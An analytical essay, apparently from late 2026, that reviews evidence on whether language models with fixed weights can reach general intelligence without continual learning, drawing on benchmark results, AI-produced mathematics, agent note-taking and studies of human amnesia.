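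In February 2026 the best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks, and the average was 17.2%. Part of the reason is that the scoring is strict. An answer must meet every item on a checklist that averages 16.6 items, so if the items were independent, a model that met each one 92% of the time would solve only about 25% of tasks. Some failures also had little to do with learning. About 35% of GPT-5.1's failed answers broke a formatting rule, while 55% ignored something in the document and 62% misapplied something in it. (A single answer can fail in several ways.)

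In one task, a user asks for an urgent drone delivery of hazardous material and wants to skip the safety checks with a command that does not exist. Gemini 3 Pro read the drone manual and correctly refused to use the command. But its delivery plan left out a safety request that the manual required, and did not specify the drone or the destination. The model had understood individual rules but did not combine them into a complete procedure.

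Models did worst when they had to work out rules from data or simulate an unfamiliar environment. GPT-5.1 solved 18.1% of these tasks, compared with 25.3% of those that supplied specialist knowledge directly. This gap matters because building on a new science requires finding rules as well as following them. More reasoning raised GPT-5.1's overall score only slightly, from 21.2% to 23.7%. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) reports that twelve existing methods also gave only limited gains over putting the whole document in the context.

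These results show that the models of early 2026 used unfamiliar documents unreliably, but they don't settle Byrnes's prediction. The inputs average about 10,000 tokens, which is closer to a long article than a textbook. Dou and colleagues have no human scores for comparison, because the experts who wrote the documents already knew the answers and other people might lack the necessary background. They also didn't train a model on the same documents to find out whether changing its weights would have worked better. All ten models are now out of date, which matters because results on other tests of learning changed a great deal during 2026.

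### Getting better at an unfamiliar game

In July 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI had language models play *Earthborne Rangers*, a little-known board game, up to 30 times in a row. Each playthrough takes a person two to four hours. The models could read the rulebook and look up cards, and the researchers encouraged them to take notes. According to Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), the models' scores stayed roughly flat.

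In the game, fatigue removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round to fatigue and a player moving at random loses 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1. They also kept choosing similar decks instead of trying others. Advice written by an experienced player helped the models complete only 2 to 3.5 more of the game's 21 objectives, so they were poor at using good notes as well as at writing them, although a more detailed guide later helped more.

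Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* measures learning by comparing a model's score after eight practice games with its score when it has to do well immediately. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 5 more objectives with practice in one setting, and other leading models completed 2 to 3 more. After the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, frontier models were scoring above the human median on average. Astra and the best human player had both found a way to exploit one card that bypasses much of the game, so the researchers removed the card from later tests.

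No weights changed during any of these runs. Models got better at learning through notes between July and October because developers released newly trained models. An outside audit in July had found that agents' notes contained contradictions and were full of irrelevant anecdotes, so there was plenty of room to improve without changing the basic design.

Models have improved even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that every frontier model tested when the benchmark launched scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% using only the notes it chose to carry forward. It scored 99.9% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. With both, it needed fewer actions than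 the median person on 96% of levels.

Astra invented its own notation for the games. For example, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" as a plan for moving two coloured mechanisms in order. In a separate test where it could run code, Astra wrote a program for finding its way through a maze with guards. It then added programs for fighting and for predicting the guards' patrols, and one that checked its predictions against what happened. This is text-level self-reprogramming in a fairly strong sense, because the model met unfamiliar rules, developed a way to represent them and used it to plan.

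It also counts against the prediction that a frozen model can only recombine a fixed set of modules, though Ruthenis could reply that mazes, patrols and search programs are familiar from training. ARC Prize built the games from basic concepts that people already have, with fixed and fairly simple rules. ARC Prize's researchers do not regard Astra as an AGI. Astra has shown that it can quickly build a working model of a small new world, which is far from founding a new field of study.

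### Which kind of update suits which kind of change

Few experiments compare text and weight changes on the same tasks. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) applied eight update methods to Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. Two changed only text. GEPA repeatedly rewrites the system prompt and keeps the best-scoring versions, while ACE edits a playbook of advice. The others included ordinary fine-tuning, self-distillation (which trains a model while keeping it close to its previous version), reinforcement learning from scored attempts, and two ways of compressing context.

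The researchers first taught the model three unrelated skills in turn: using software tools, answering financial questions and answering biology questions. Only SDFT, a self-distillation method, finished at or above its starting score in all three subjects. The context-compression methods added little. GEPA raised the finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after the biology stage because GEPA carried a single prompt from stage to stage and kept rewriting it. A scaffold could have saved the finance prompt and reloaded it for financial questions, so the forgetting is a weakness of GEPA and not of text in general.

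The next test measured whether the model learned facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia and still knew facts that had not. With GEPA, the model learned the most new facts, but its score on the unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. With SDFT, that score fell further, from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, did best overall because the model learned some new facts without losing old ones.

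However, many of the Wikipedia changes affected only formatting. When the researchers removed these and gave credit for partly correct answers, self-distillation no longer damaged old facts, and most methods learned almost nothing. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, still scored about 0.22 on the new facts, which is a small advantage.

In a third test, the model read companies' annual reports and predicted whether their shares would rise or fall over the next 30 days. Share prices are very noisy, so GRPO often reinforced wrong answers and got worse. Rewritten prompts also did badly on later years. SDFT reached about 62% accuracy on later years, versus roughly 50% for the untrained model. That is encouraging but not conclusive, because each year had only 50 test reports, and random guessing would get at least 31 right about 6% of the time.

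The last test was a series of linked actions in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. A playbook raised the success rate of a 32-billion-weight model from 32.4% to 46.5% on three-step tasks. Fine-tuning on a stronger agent's work raised the 8-billion-weight model's rate from zero to 40.0%. We can't tell from these figures whether changing the text or changing the weights works better, because the models and the sources of help were different.

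The researchers conclude that continual learning "is not a single capability" and that different kinds of change need different updates. This makes sense because a method that preserves old knowledge helps when the evidence is noisy but hurts when a fact has actually changed. They also conclude that prompts alone are not enough in most of these settings. This is less convincing for frozen models in general, because they tested a small model with its reasoning mode switched off, and small models gain little from notes. They acknowledge that larger models, or models that reason, may behave differently.

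Text and weight changes can also work together. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) tested 14 methods and combinations of methods with a 9-billion-weight model on 109 tasks, in settings such as code repositories and databases. Keeping past experience in the context led to shorter attempts and fewer lookups. Adding GRPO training raised the average score for every way of keeping that experience, while adding self-distillation had mixed effects. This suggests that text can store what the agent has found out about its surroundings, while training improves how it uses that text.

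### Learning over several days

ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) followed agents for much longer than most tests do. Its 134 tasks include scientific problems, large software projects and machine-checked proofs, and take human experts an average of 57 hours. Agents worked on each task for at least 12 hours and could submit attempts and receive feedback along the way. Averaged over all the tasks, their scores closely followed the curve

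S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here t is the time spent, S_max is the highest score the curve can reach, t_mid is the time needed to reach half of S_max, and β sets how steep the curve is. For example, if t_mid is 2 hours and β is 1, an agent reaches 86% of S_max after 12 hours and 97% after 72.

S(t) records the best score so far, so it can never fall and would rise even if an agent just made many separate attempts. Agents with continuous experience outperformed agents that kept starting again, which is better evidence of learning. Longer contexts also helped them retain what they had learned. Across model generations, learning speed roughly doubled every three months.

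The longest runs lasted 72 hours and covered only 18 tasks. On Byrnes's scale, which runs from a minute of genius to a century of new science, three days is much closer to the minute. The fitted curve cannot show what would happen in longer runs, because its formula has a ceiling built in and several other S-shaped curves fit almost as well. Most of the tasks also come from fields that are well covered in the models' training data, such as programming and mathematics. An agent may spend the three days learning about one codebase or one proof while relying on methods that were already in its weights.

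## What deployed systems with fixed weights have done

In Ruthenis's 2023 test, an AI runs into an unsolved mathematical problem while writing software. It must recognise the problem rather than make up a solution or borrow a formula that doesn't apply. It must then build layers of new concepts to solve the problem, splitting off sub-problems and solving those too, and finish with a working program. Ideally, it also designs experiments to check its work.

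Ruthenis required AIs to do this often and in most fields, with about as little preparation as GPT-4 needed to write a graduate-level essay. The system also had to resemble current language models. The commenter who had asked Ruthenis for a test objected that very few living people could do all this without help. Failing the test would therefore be poor evidence that a system lacks general intelligence, but passing it would still be strong evidence that the system has it.

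### How much of the test AI has passed

AI now solves open mathematical problems often and with little preparation. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, written by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the problems come from most broad areas of mathematics. The model fully solved 63% of them and proved special cases of another 27%. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average amount of computing used at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

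OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems that mathematicians had left unsolved, and it fully solved about 6% of them. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result cost between $100 and $1,000. They also note that OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders can't check how much help the other prompts contained.

Ruthenis had worried that the credit for discoveries might belong to the people who picked out the good results. In an extreme example, a program prints random text while trillions of people rerun it and publish only the outputs that contain important proofs. They would eventually publish discoveries, but the program would deserve no credit. Such selection explains very little of the October results. Keeping one problem in eleven takes about as much information as answering three or four yes-or-no questions, whereas a proof can run to dozens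 of pages in which nearly every line has to be right. People did contribute by choosing the problems, and mathematicians had spent decades working out which questions were worth asking.

The problem is also supposed to come up in the middle of another task, but for the October results OpenAI gave the model its problems directly, already stated in mathematical terms. An engineer whose program gives strange answers first has to work out that the cause is a gap in the theory and not a bug. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did something similar on a small scale when it worked out the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games, but those games contained no unsolved mathematics.

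It also matters whether the model can recognise a failed proof. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and another 14 had needed repairs. These numbers are small for a release of this size, but they cover only what OpenAI chose to publish. The model also failed on more than 3,600 problems. It passes this part of the test easily if it usually reported that it had failed on those, but if it usually wrote a confident false proof that a checker then rejected, the checker recognised the failures, not the model.

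### Layers of results and layers of concepts

Some of the October papers build on others. One settles whether any algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, if it has a solution in fractions. Its 62-page proof depends on two other new results from the same release. Another paper concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain zeros of the zeta function all lie on the centre line of a strip of width 1. The model proved that none of them lies more than three-quarters of the way from the centre line to the edge, and four other papers in the release cite this result. (A proof of the full hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November.)

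Later runs must have had some access to the earlier results, but OpenAI didn't explain how in its announcement. If someone pasted the earlier proofs into the context, the change was in the text, which a frozen model can use. If OpenAI trained the model on its earlier proofs, the weights changed between the earlier and later runs.

Ruthenis's test requires new concepts built on new concepts, and a new theorem that rests on another new theorem does not quite meet it either. The paper on the zeta function contains a new sieve, a type of counting method, but its stated contribution is making two existing methods compatible. Ruthenis had been unsure whether applying known theory in a new place should count as new mathematics. Much of human mathematics consists of such applications, so a rule that excluded them would also exclude most mathematicians.

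Working out what existing definitions imply, however difficult, is still different from introducing a concept that reorganises a subject. Mathematicians introduced the concept of a group while studying equations, and it turned out to describe symmetries of every kind. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the "clever new ideas" in the October papers could do all sorts of new things with them. If he is right, the papers contain more than long calculations, but it will probably take years of follow-up work to show whether any of the ideas is as useful as the concept of a group.

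### How many fields

Early in 2026, AI's greatest mathematical successes had come from questions posed by Paul Erdős, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. Later results covered more of mathematics. The ten that OpenAI published in August, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), ranged from high-dimensional geometry and coding theory to group theory and operator algebras, and the October release was broader still.

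All of this is mathematics or close to it, where a computer can often check the answer. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) argues that the new system might be a real step toward AGI, or might only be a clever combination of synthetic training data and Lean, the proof-checking software, that doesn't generalize outside mathematics. He also complains that OpenAI disclosed nothing about the architecture, the training or the failure rate. OpenAI did publish the number of problems attempted, which gives a rough failure rate. The rest of his complaint is valid, and it affects the clause about resembling current models, because outsiders can't tell how much the system resembles them.

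AI has passed the part of the test that looked hardest in 2023, deriving new mathematics often and cheaply. The October results don't show an agent discovering for itself, during other work, that it needs new theory. They also leave open whether AI could do as well in fields without a proof checker. A language model limited to a small stock of fixed modules would be unlikely to produce this record, so either the modules can be combined far more productively than Ruthenis expected in 2023 or the model can make new ones.

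### Whether the weights were fixed

Mathematical results count against the necessity claim only if the system's weights stayed the same while it worked. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof changed its weights by training itself on easier versions of each hard problem before solving it. Ordinary products don't work that way. The chatbot Claude, for example, remembers a user by reading from a separate database while its weights stay frozen, as *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, explains.

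| Result in 2026 | System | Weights during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Ten mathematical results, August | internal version of OpenAI's Astra | unclear, though the cost in tokens suggests ordinary inference |
| About half of those ten again | public version of Anthropic's Claude Fable | fixed |
| Navier–Stokes proof, September | about 10,000 agents with an internal OpenAI model | unclear |
| 372 problems, October | unreleased OpenAI model | OpenAI's announcement does not say |
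| Software tasks of up to 27 hours, November | public models | fixed |

OpenAI reported that the August results cost about $2,000 in total at the prices it charges for one of its public models (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). The October results were described in hours of ChatGPT Pro use. Both figures suggest that OpenAI simply ran the model, but neither rules out extra training.

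The second row of the table is therefore better evidence about frozen models than the more famous results. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said that Claude Fable reproduced about half of Astra's ten results within 24 hours. Fable worked autonomously from a generic prompt and had no internet access, so it could not look up the proofs. Alpöge works for a competitor of OpenAI, and he chose problems he knew an AI could solve, which makes the success rate look better than it would on a fresh list. Even so, about five proofs of this standard from a publicly available model are enough to show that a model can produce new mathematics of this kind without changing its weights while it works.

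Leech and colleagues estimate that each October result took between 1 million and 20 million tokens. The largest contexts in common use hold 1 to 2 million, so work at the upper end of this range could not fit in one context. The agent would have had to make several separate attempts, or summarise its progress and continue from the summary. If it summarised, text the model had written itself would have guided its later thinking.

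### Longer tasks

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation tasks, they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

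A model with fixed weights can therefore do work that takes a specialist more than three full days. During such a task, it has to keep track of what it has tried, detect its mistakes and change its approach, using only its activations and the text it writes. Many people in 2023 would have expected this to require a kind of learning that language models lacked.

But the 27 hours is how long a person needs, and the person may spend a day of that reading about an unfamiliar programming library that was in the model's training data. So a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model learned something that takes a person 27 hours to learn. Time horizons can grow because developers have trained more knowledge into the weights, even if models have become no better at learning on the job. A better measure of learning would use tasks for which neither the person nor the model has any background. Epoch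 AI's board game comes close, and the gains from practice there were modest.

### Notes, summaries and documentation

When a deployed agent finishes a task, it can save what it learned as short memories, such as "this company prefers German", that will go into every future context. It can also write longer documentation, which stays on disk until the agent needs it, and record where to find it in one of the memories. Programmers who use Claude often keep a short file of instructions that every new agent reads first and that points to more detailed files. Many agents also summarise a long task when the context is nearly full and then continue from the summary.

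*Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay from 2026, argues that this is enough for most practical purposes, even if nobody finds a good way to update weights during use. In its illustrative example, a model with a context of 1 million tokens reserves half for the task at hand. It does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of memories after each one, so the other half fills up in 50 days. By then the developer has released a better model with a longer context, which inherits the notes, shortens them and carries on. If the model added only 1,000 tokens of memories a day, the space would last 500 days.

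The essay concedes that agents' notes don't work very well yet. To write a good one, a model has to distinguish what it learned during the task from what was already in its weights, because a fresh copy will have only what was in the weights. It also has to predict how that copy will react to the note. Reading notes takes skill too. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, kept bringing up a saved note in conversations where it was irrelevant.

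Developers could train models to do this better. In the essay's proposal, a model completes a task and writes notes, then a fresh copy uses them on further tasks. The score rewards good performance by both copies and penalizes long notes. About nine in ten of the later tasks resemble the first. Most of the rest are unrelated, so that the model also learns when to ignore its notes. Nobody had tested this sketch when the essay appeared, but it requires no new architecture.

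Some researchers reply that language models handle large amounts of interrelated new material poorly in context. A model can look up a separate fact, such as a user's preferred language, when it needs it, but design decisions in a large engineering project constrain one another. Ten decisions form 45 pairs that might conflict, and a hundred form 4,950. An engineer who has worked on the project for a year usually senses a conflict without checking every pair. A model that reads the decisions afresh has to find the conflict each time and may miss it.

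The CL-bench results support this reply, since Gemini 3 Pro followed individual rules from the drone manual but failed to combine them. The reply is less convincing as a claim about all frozen models, because the models tested date from February 2026 or earlier. Software can also help a model find what it needs in a long text. A commenter on *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes recursive language models, which store the text as a variable in a Python program, search it with code, and call themselves on selected pieces. This method improved results even on texts that would have fit in the context, although runs with GPT-5 took several times as long. It helps most when the answer lies in a few places, and probably less when every part of the text affects every other part.

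The essay also distinguishes between having the right information and being more intelligent. It argues that adults don't become more intelligent with experience either, so agents can wait for the next model to make them more intelligent. But it acknowledges that adults keep gaining knowledge and skills, and Byrnes thinks notes can't supply skills. Most of the essay's examples of memories are facts that an employee could learn in a week. They show that notes can replace much of what someone learns in a new job, but they don't show that notes can replace twenty years of practice.

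### Forecasts about continual learning

In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called language models' lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem". He thought it was a major obstacle to general intelligence that nobody would solve within the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with him on Patel's podcast some months later. But in August 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that the problem was easier than it seemed. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, predicted that in 2026 "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way".

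Whether Douglas's prediction was right depends on what counts as satisfying. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the news site Transformer that a system with human-level learning would have to collect its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was trying to solve, and take in new information without overwriting old information. None of the models in the previous sections does all of this. The ones that update their weights are mostly small and rely on people to prepare the data, while the large ones that keep notes still use them unevenly. With less than a month of 2026 left, the prediction looks too optimistic by Liu's standard.

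Between July and October, frontier models went from almost no improvement with practice on Epoch AI's board game to clear improvement. If agents keep getting more out of their notes, many users may stop caring whether the learning happens in the weights. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, had expected further scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning, and he thought researchers were drawn to continual learning mostly because it was interesting. Mowshowitz predicted that models would transform the world even if they never learned continually.

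In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. A major reason he changed his mind was the speed of AI's progress in mathematics.

In 2025, Patel predicted that continual learning would remain unsolved for years and that this would hold AI back. The first prediction has so far been true of the strict version of continual learning. In mathematics, though, the lack of it held AI back much less than he suggested, since models produced hundreds of new results without any publicly known breakthrough in continual learning. Mathematics may be unusually favourable because a proof depends on few private or local facts, and a newcomer with enough talent and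 the right books can sometimes solve a famous problem. A hospital manager or a diplomat relies much more on what they have learned about particular people and places.

### New weights every few months

Nearly all the progress from 2023 to 2026 came from developers replacing one model with another. METR's time horizon rose from one hour to 27 hours across a series of models, each with new weights, and scores on Epoch AI's board game and ARC-AGI-3 also rose from one model to the next. The industry as a whole is therefore a system that changes its weights, even though each model it releases stays fixed.

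If a frozen model proves a theorem in three hours, then a frozen model was enough for that theorem, however recently the developer trained it. But because developers keep retraining and replacing models, nobody can use the industry's rapid improvement to predict what one model would achieve if they stopped. That model could draw only on its notes, its tools and whatever people published.

The frozen periods can also be very short. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has updated one of its models with data from users' coding sessions as often as every five hours. *Prosaic Continual Learning* points out that if developers released a new model every day or hour, a series of frozen models with inherited notes would work just like a model that keeps learning. Human memory may work similarly, with a temporary store during the day and slower changes afterwards. The necessity claim is about changes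 while the system runs, and with a new version every five hours it is hard to say whether the system is one running learner or a series of finished products.

Notes can also enter a later model's weights through training. One commenter on the essay recommends publishing documentation where developers will collect it as training data, so that each new model has already learned part of it. This is slow; in early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a knowledge cutoff of May 2025. Publishing also doesn't work for a company that wants to keep its methods secret.

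Retraining can make even a single result hard to interpret. In September OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits the proof to an internal system. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on related problems with Alpöge for almost a year, and they had put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Willison (2026) recounts in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on those sessions. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but he got no answer about training. Live Science later reported that OpenAI denied having seen the work and said that his prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the model.

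If the drafts had been in the training data, the model's weights might already have contained the central idea. The proof would still be correct, but it would be weaker evidence that a model with fixed weights can come up with such an idea while it runs. The same uncertainty applies, to a lesser degree, to any model whose developer keeps the training data secret.

### Decades without help

The Navier–Stokes agents found their proof about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first of them. If all 10,000 had run for the whole time, their combined running time would have been about 100 years. That equals the century in Byrnes's thought experiment about a sealed data centre, but there each generation starts from what the last one worked out, many times over. The agents had less than four days to build on one another's discoveries, and they started from mathematics that people had developed over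 centuries.

Extending METR's trend doesn't fill this gap, because the future points would again belong to newly trained models. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow from 27 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours in less than two years, and to a twenty-year career of 40,000 hours in a little over three. Nobody could measure a twenty-year horizon directly, because METR couldn't hire people to spend twenty years on a test task.

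In *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, Ruthenis predicted that language models would not invent whole new fields on their own. The results of 2026 don't clearly contradict this, because they answer existing questions in existing fields. They don't confirm it either, because it often takes years to recognise that a paper has started a new field, and OpenAI's first historically important result of this kind came only in May.

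Outsiders also can't learn much from the published results about how the models reached them. OpenAI released summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the October results, but summaries the company chose to publish may leave out the failed attempts and borrowed ideas that would show where a concept came from. Someone who sees only the finished proof can't tell whether the model invented a method or recognised a disguised version of one from its training.

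Developers usually replace a frontier model within months and have strong commercial reasons to do so. No one has left a model with fixed weights to work alone with its notes and tools for even a year, so there is no record of success or failure over periods that long.

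## Evidence from human and animal minds

People with anterograde amnesia can often hold a conversation, follow an argument and describe their childhood, but by the next day they have forgotten the conversation. Behrouz and colleagues and the essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* both compare a frozen model to such a person, because nothing the model reads changes its weights. People with amnesia rely on diaries, whiteboards and written logs, and developers give models notes files for the same reason.

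Either side can use the comparison between people with amnesia and frozen models. If people with amnesia still reason well, thinking does not depend on forming lasting memories, but if they can never master a new subject, they are a human example of the failure that critics of frozen models predict.

### Henry Molaison

Henry Molaison, known in the medical literature as H.M., had such severe epilepsy that he could not work. On 1 September 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed tissue from both of his temporal lobes, reaching 8 cm back from their tips. This probably destroyed the front two-thirds of his hippocampus, a curved structure deep in each side of the brain. His seizures became less disabling, but he could no longer recognise the hospital staff or find his way to the bathroom.

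*Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) reports that in April 1955 Molaison gave the date as March 1953 and denied having spoken to a doctor he had just left. He scored 67 on a memory scale with an average of 100. Yet his IQ was 112, up from 104 before the operation, perhaps because he was less drowsy, and a long series of tests found no deficit in abstract thinking or reasoning. At home he did the same jigsaw puzzles day after day and got no better at them.

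An IQ test consists mostly of short problems that stay in view while the person works. Molaison's score is good evidence that a person can still solve such problems without being able to store new memories, but we can infer little from it about work that takes a week. Scoville and Milner found that their worst-affected patients could keep a three-digit number in mind for several minutes, but lost it as soon as their attention moved to something else. A frozen model can keep far more information available, since a context of 128,000 tokens holds about as much as a 300-page book.

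Molaison was also very poor at learning new facts. Duff, Covington and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus*, describe an attempt to teach him eight rare words, such as "quotidian" and "manumit". Healthy people needed about seven rounds of practice. Molaison had learned none of the words after 20 rounds, and the experimenters estimated that he would have needed 335. He later showed a little knowledge of some people who had become famous since his operation, though he might recognise a name as famous without knowing whether it belonged to a man or a woman.

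Other people with severe amnesia have done much better in daily life. *Successful life outcome and management of real-world memory demands* (2008) describes Angie, who had a head injury in 1985. Her memory index was 49 and her IQ was 126, and she had developed "remarkable real-world life abilities". The paper presents her as unique among published cases, so her case shows only that such an outcome is possible.

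### Growing up with amnesia

Molaison had finished high school before he lost his memory, so a harder test is whether someone can acquire an education without a working hippocampus. *Differential effects of early hippocampal pathology on episodic and semantic memory* (Vargha-Khadem, Gadian and colleagues, 1997) describes three young people, Beth, Jon and Kate, with damage to the hippocampus on both sides. One was injured at birth, one by the age of four and one at nine. Their hippocampi were 43% to 61% of normal size, and Duff and colleagues note that a loss of about 40% may mean nearly all the neurons are gone.

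All three had severe amnesia. In one test, a computer showed them 20 objects, each in its own place on the screen. Each place then lit up, and they had to choose which of two objects belonged there. Healthy people learned where every object belonged in one or two rounds, with about four errors. Vargha-Khadem and colleagues stopped the patients after ten rounds, when they had made 75, 86 and 95 errors in 200 answers, compared with about 100 expected from guessing.

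Nevertheless, all three attended mainstream schools, and their language, literacy and factual knowledge were in the low average to average range. A later group of 18 people with similar injuries had an average IQ of 95 and an average memory score of 61, according to *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia* (Elward and Vargha-Khadem, 2018). Their working memory, reading and arithmetic were normal. According to *Imagining fictitious and future experiences*, Jon had an IQ of 114 at 28, although his hippocampi were about half the normal size.

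These patients lack memories of particular events, which psychologists call episodic memory, but remember general facts well, which is called semantic memory. Jon once climbed 171 steps out of an underground station because the lift was broken. When he reached the laboratory, he told the researchers that he had taken the lift. When they asked how he knew, he said he always took it.

Psychologists disagree about how such patients learn facts. Tulving and Markowitsch (1998), in *Episodic and Declarative Memory*, accepted that the hippocampus is necessary for remembering events but not for learning facts. Larry Squire and Stuart Zola thought instead that the patients had enough episodic memory left to learn slowly and laboriously. Duff and colleagues also think the hippocampus is necessary for normal fact learning, because nobody has reliably shown a patient learning every kind of fact at a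 normal rate.

### Brains that kept changing

On either account, lasting learning continued in these patients. In one experiment, healthy people needed three rounds to learn some new facts, while Jon knew only half of them after six. Twelve weeks later their scores were nearly the same, mostly because the healthy people had forgotten so much. Pauly-Takacs and Moulin (2025, *Slowly learned but not forgotten*) taught 12 abbreviations to CJ, a boy who became amnesic after brain tumours. He needed much more practice than his younger sister, but five years later he recalled nine and she recalled three. He may have come across some of them elsewhere, since they included VAT and SMS, but he clearly retained knowledge without remembering the lessons.

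Even Molaison could improve at some tasks. Milner had him trace the outline of a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror. He got better over three days, though each day he believed he had never seen the task before. *Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff's Syndrome* describes nine people with that syndrome, another cause of severe amnesia, who learned to keep a stylus on a target circling on a turntable and retained the skill.

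Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, point out that Molaison needed spoken instructions every time. They argue that he had gained precision but not a complete skill, because a skilled person also knows what to do. In the terms of the interpreter claim, the spoken instructions were the program, and his brain got better at carrying it out. A frozen model can receive the same instructions every day, but because its weights are fixed, it does not get better at following them from one day to the next.

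The comparison with amnesia is inexact because a frozen model can hold far more in its context than Molaison could hold in mind, but lacks the slow learning that he kept. He is therefore not an example of a general intelligence with a fixed brain. Jon learned nearly everything he knew after his injury, so his education does not show that a person can manage without lasting change either. It suggests that a mind can learn a wide range of things without a detailed record of each day, provided that it can still learn slowly from repetition.

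### Seconds, hours and years

When someone does a sum in their head, the intermediate results exist largely as patterns of activity in neurons. Since the early 1970s, researchers have recorded neurons in monkeys that keep firing during the seconds between a signal and the animal's chance to act on it. Lasting learning involves changes to synapses, the connections between neurons. In the 1960s, Bernard Agranoff and colleagues gave goldfish a drug that stops cells from making proteins. The fish learned to avoid a shock during the session but had forgotten how days later, which suggests that remembering something for days requires a process that learning it within minutes does not.

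According to the Society for Neuroscience (2020), Squire provided the first evidence that human memories can keep becoming more resistant to disruption for years, as they come to depend less on the hippocampus and more on the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. Molaison fits this pattern, because he had lost parts of the three years before his operation while his early memories seemed intact. Elward and Vargha-Khadem describe a fast system in the hippocampus, which can record something after one exposure, and a slow one in the cortex. According to one theory, slow learning protects the cortex from catastrophic forgetting.

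The division between activity and synapses is not that clean, because some synapses strengthen for about a second after a burst of firing. In 2008 Gianluigi Mongillo and colleagues proposed that the brain uses this effect to keep items in working memory. A person may therefore change some connections even during a short calculation. Such changes would resemble the temporary table that attention computes from a model's context, and would be poor evidence that a thinking machine needs lasting updates to its weights.

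Which parts of this evidence could support the necessity claim depends on how strictly we read the claim. If an AGI only has to be able to form a new plan or method as it works, changes that last for seconds or minutes may be enough, and frozen models have those. To rule out frozen models, we would have to argue that an AGI needs the slower changes and that they do something text cannot, as Byrnes does in his argument from lifetime learning.

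People need slow changes to become experts. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A master placed about 16 pieces correctly and a beginner about four. When the pieces were arranged at random, the master lost nearly all of this advantage. Years of play had taught the master to see familiar groups of pieces as units, and a beginner could not do that in five seconds even after reading a page of advice.

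But people may need this kind of learning partly because they can hold so little in mind at once, perhaps four unrelated items. A chemistry student has to store the textbook in their synapses because they can't hold it all in mind while they think, whereas a model can keep the whole book in its context. The tests with unfamiliar documents suggest that models often use such material badly, so a large context does not remove the need for expertise. Still, the human need for lasting change may not apply to a machine with a different kind of working memory.

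### What separates people from other animals

Human brains resemble those of other apes in many ways, but only people have developed science and mathematics. In *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, Ruthenis says that studying language models may teach us as little about AGI as studying gorilla neurology would about winning a debate on moral philosophy. The comparison assumes that people have something gorillas lack altogether.

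In the exchange with cfoster0, Ruthenis identified this as the general algorithm that lets people work out good moves from the rules of noughts and crosses. When an animal tries an unfamiliar fruit, it learns from the taste both what the fruit is and whether to eat it. Ruthenis thinks a mind without the algorithm could not use a concept it had merely thought up, because it would not know how to plan with it.

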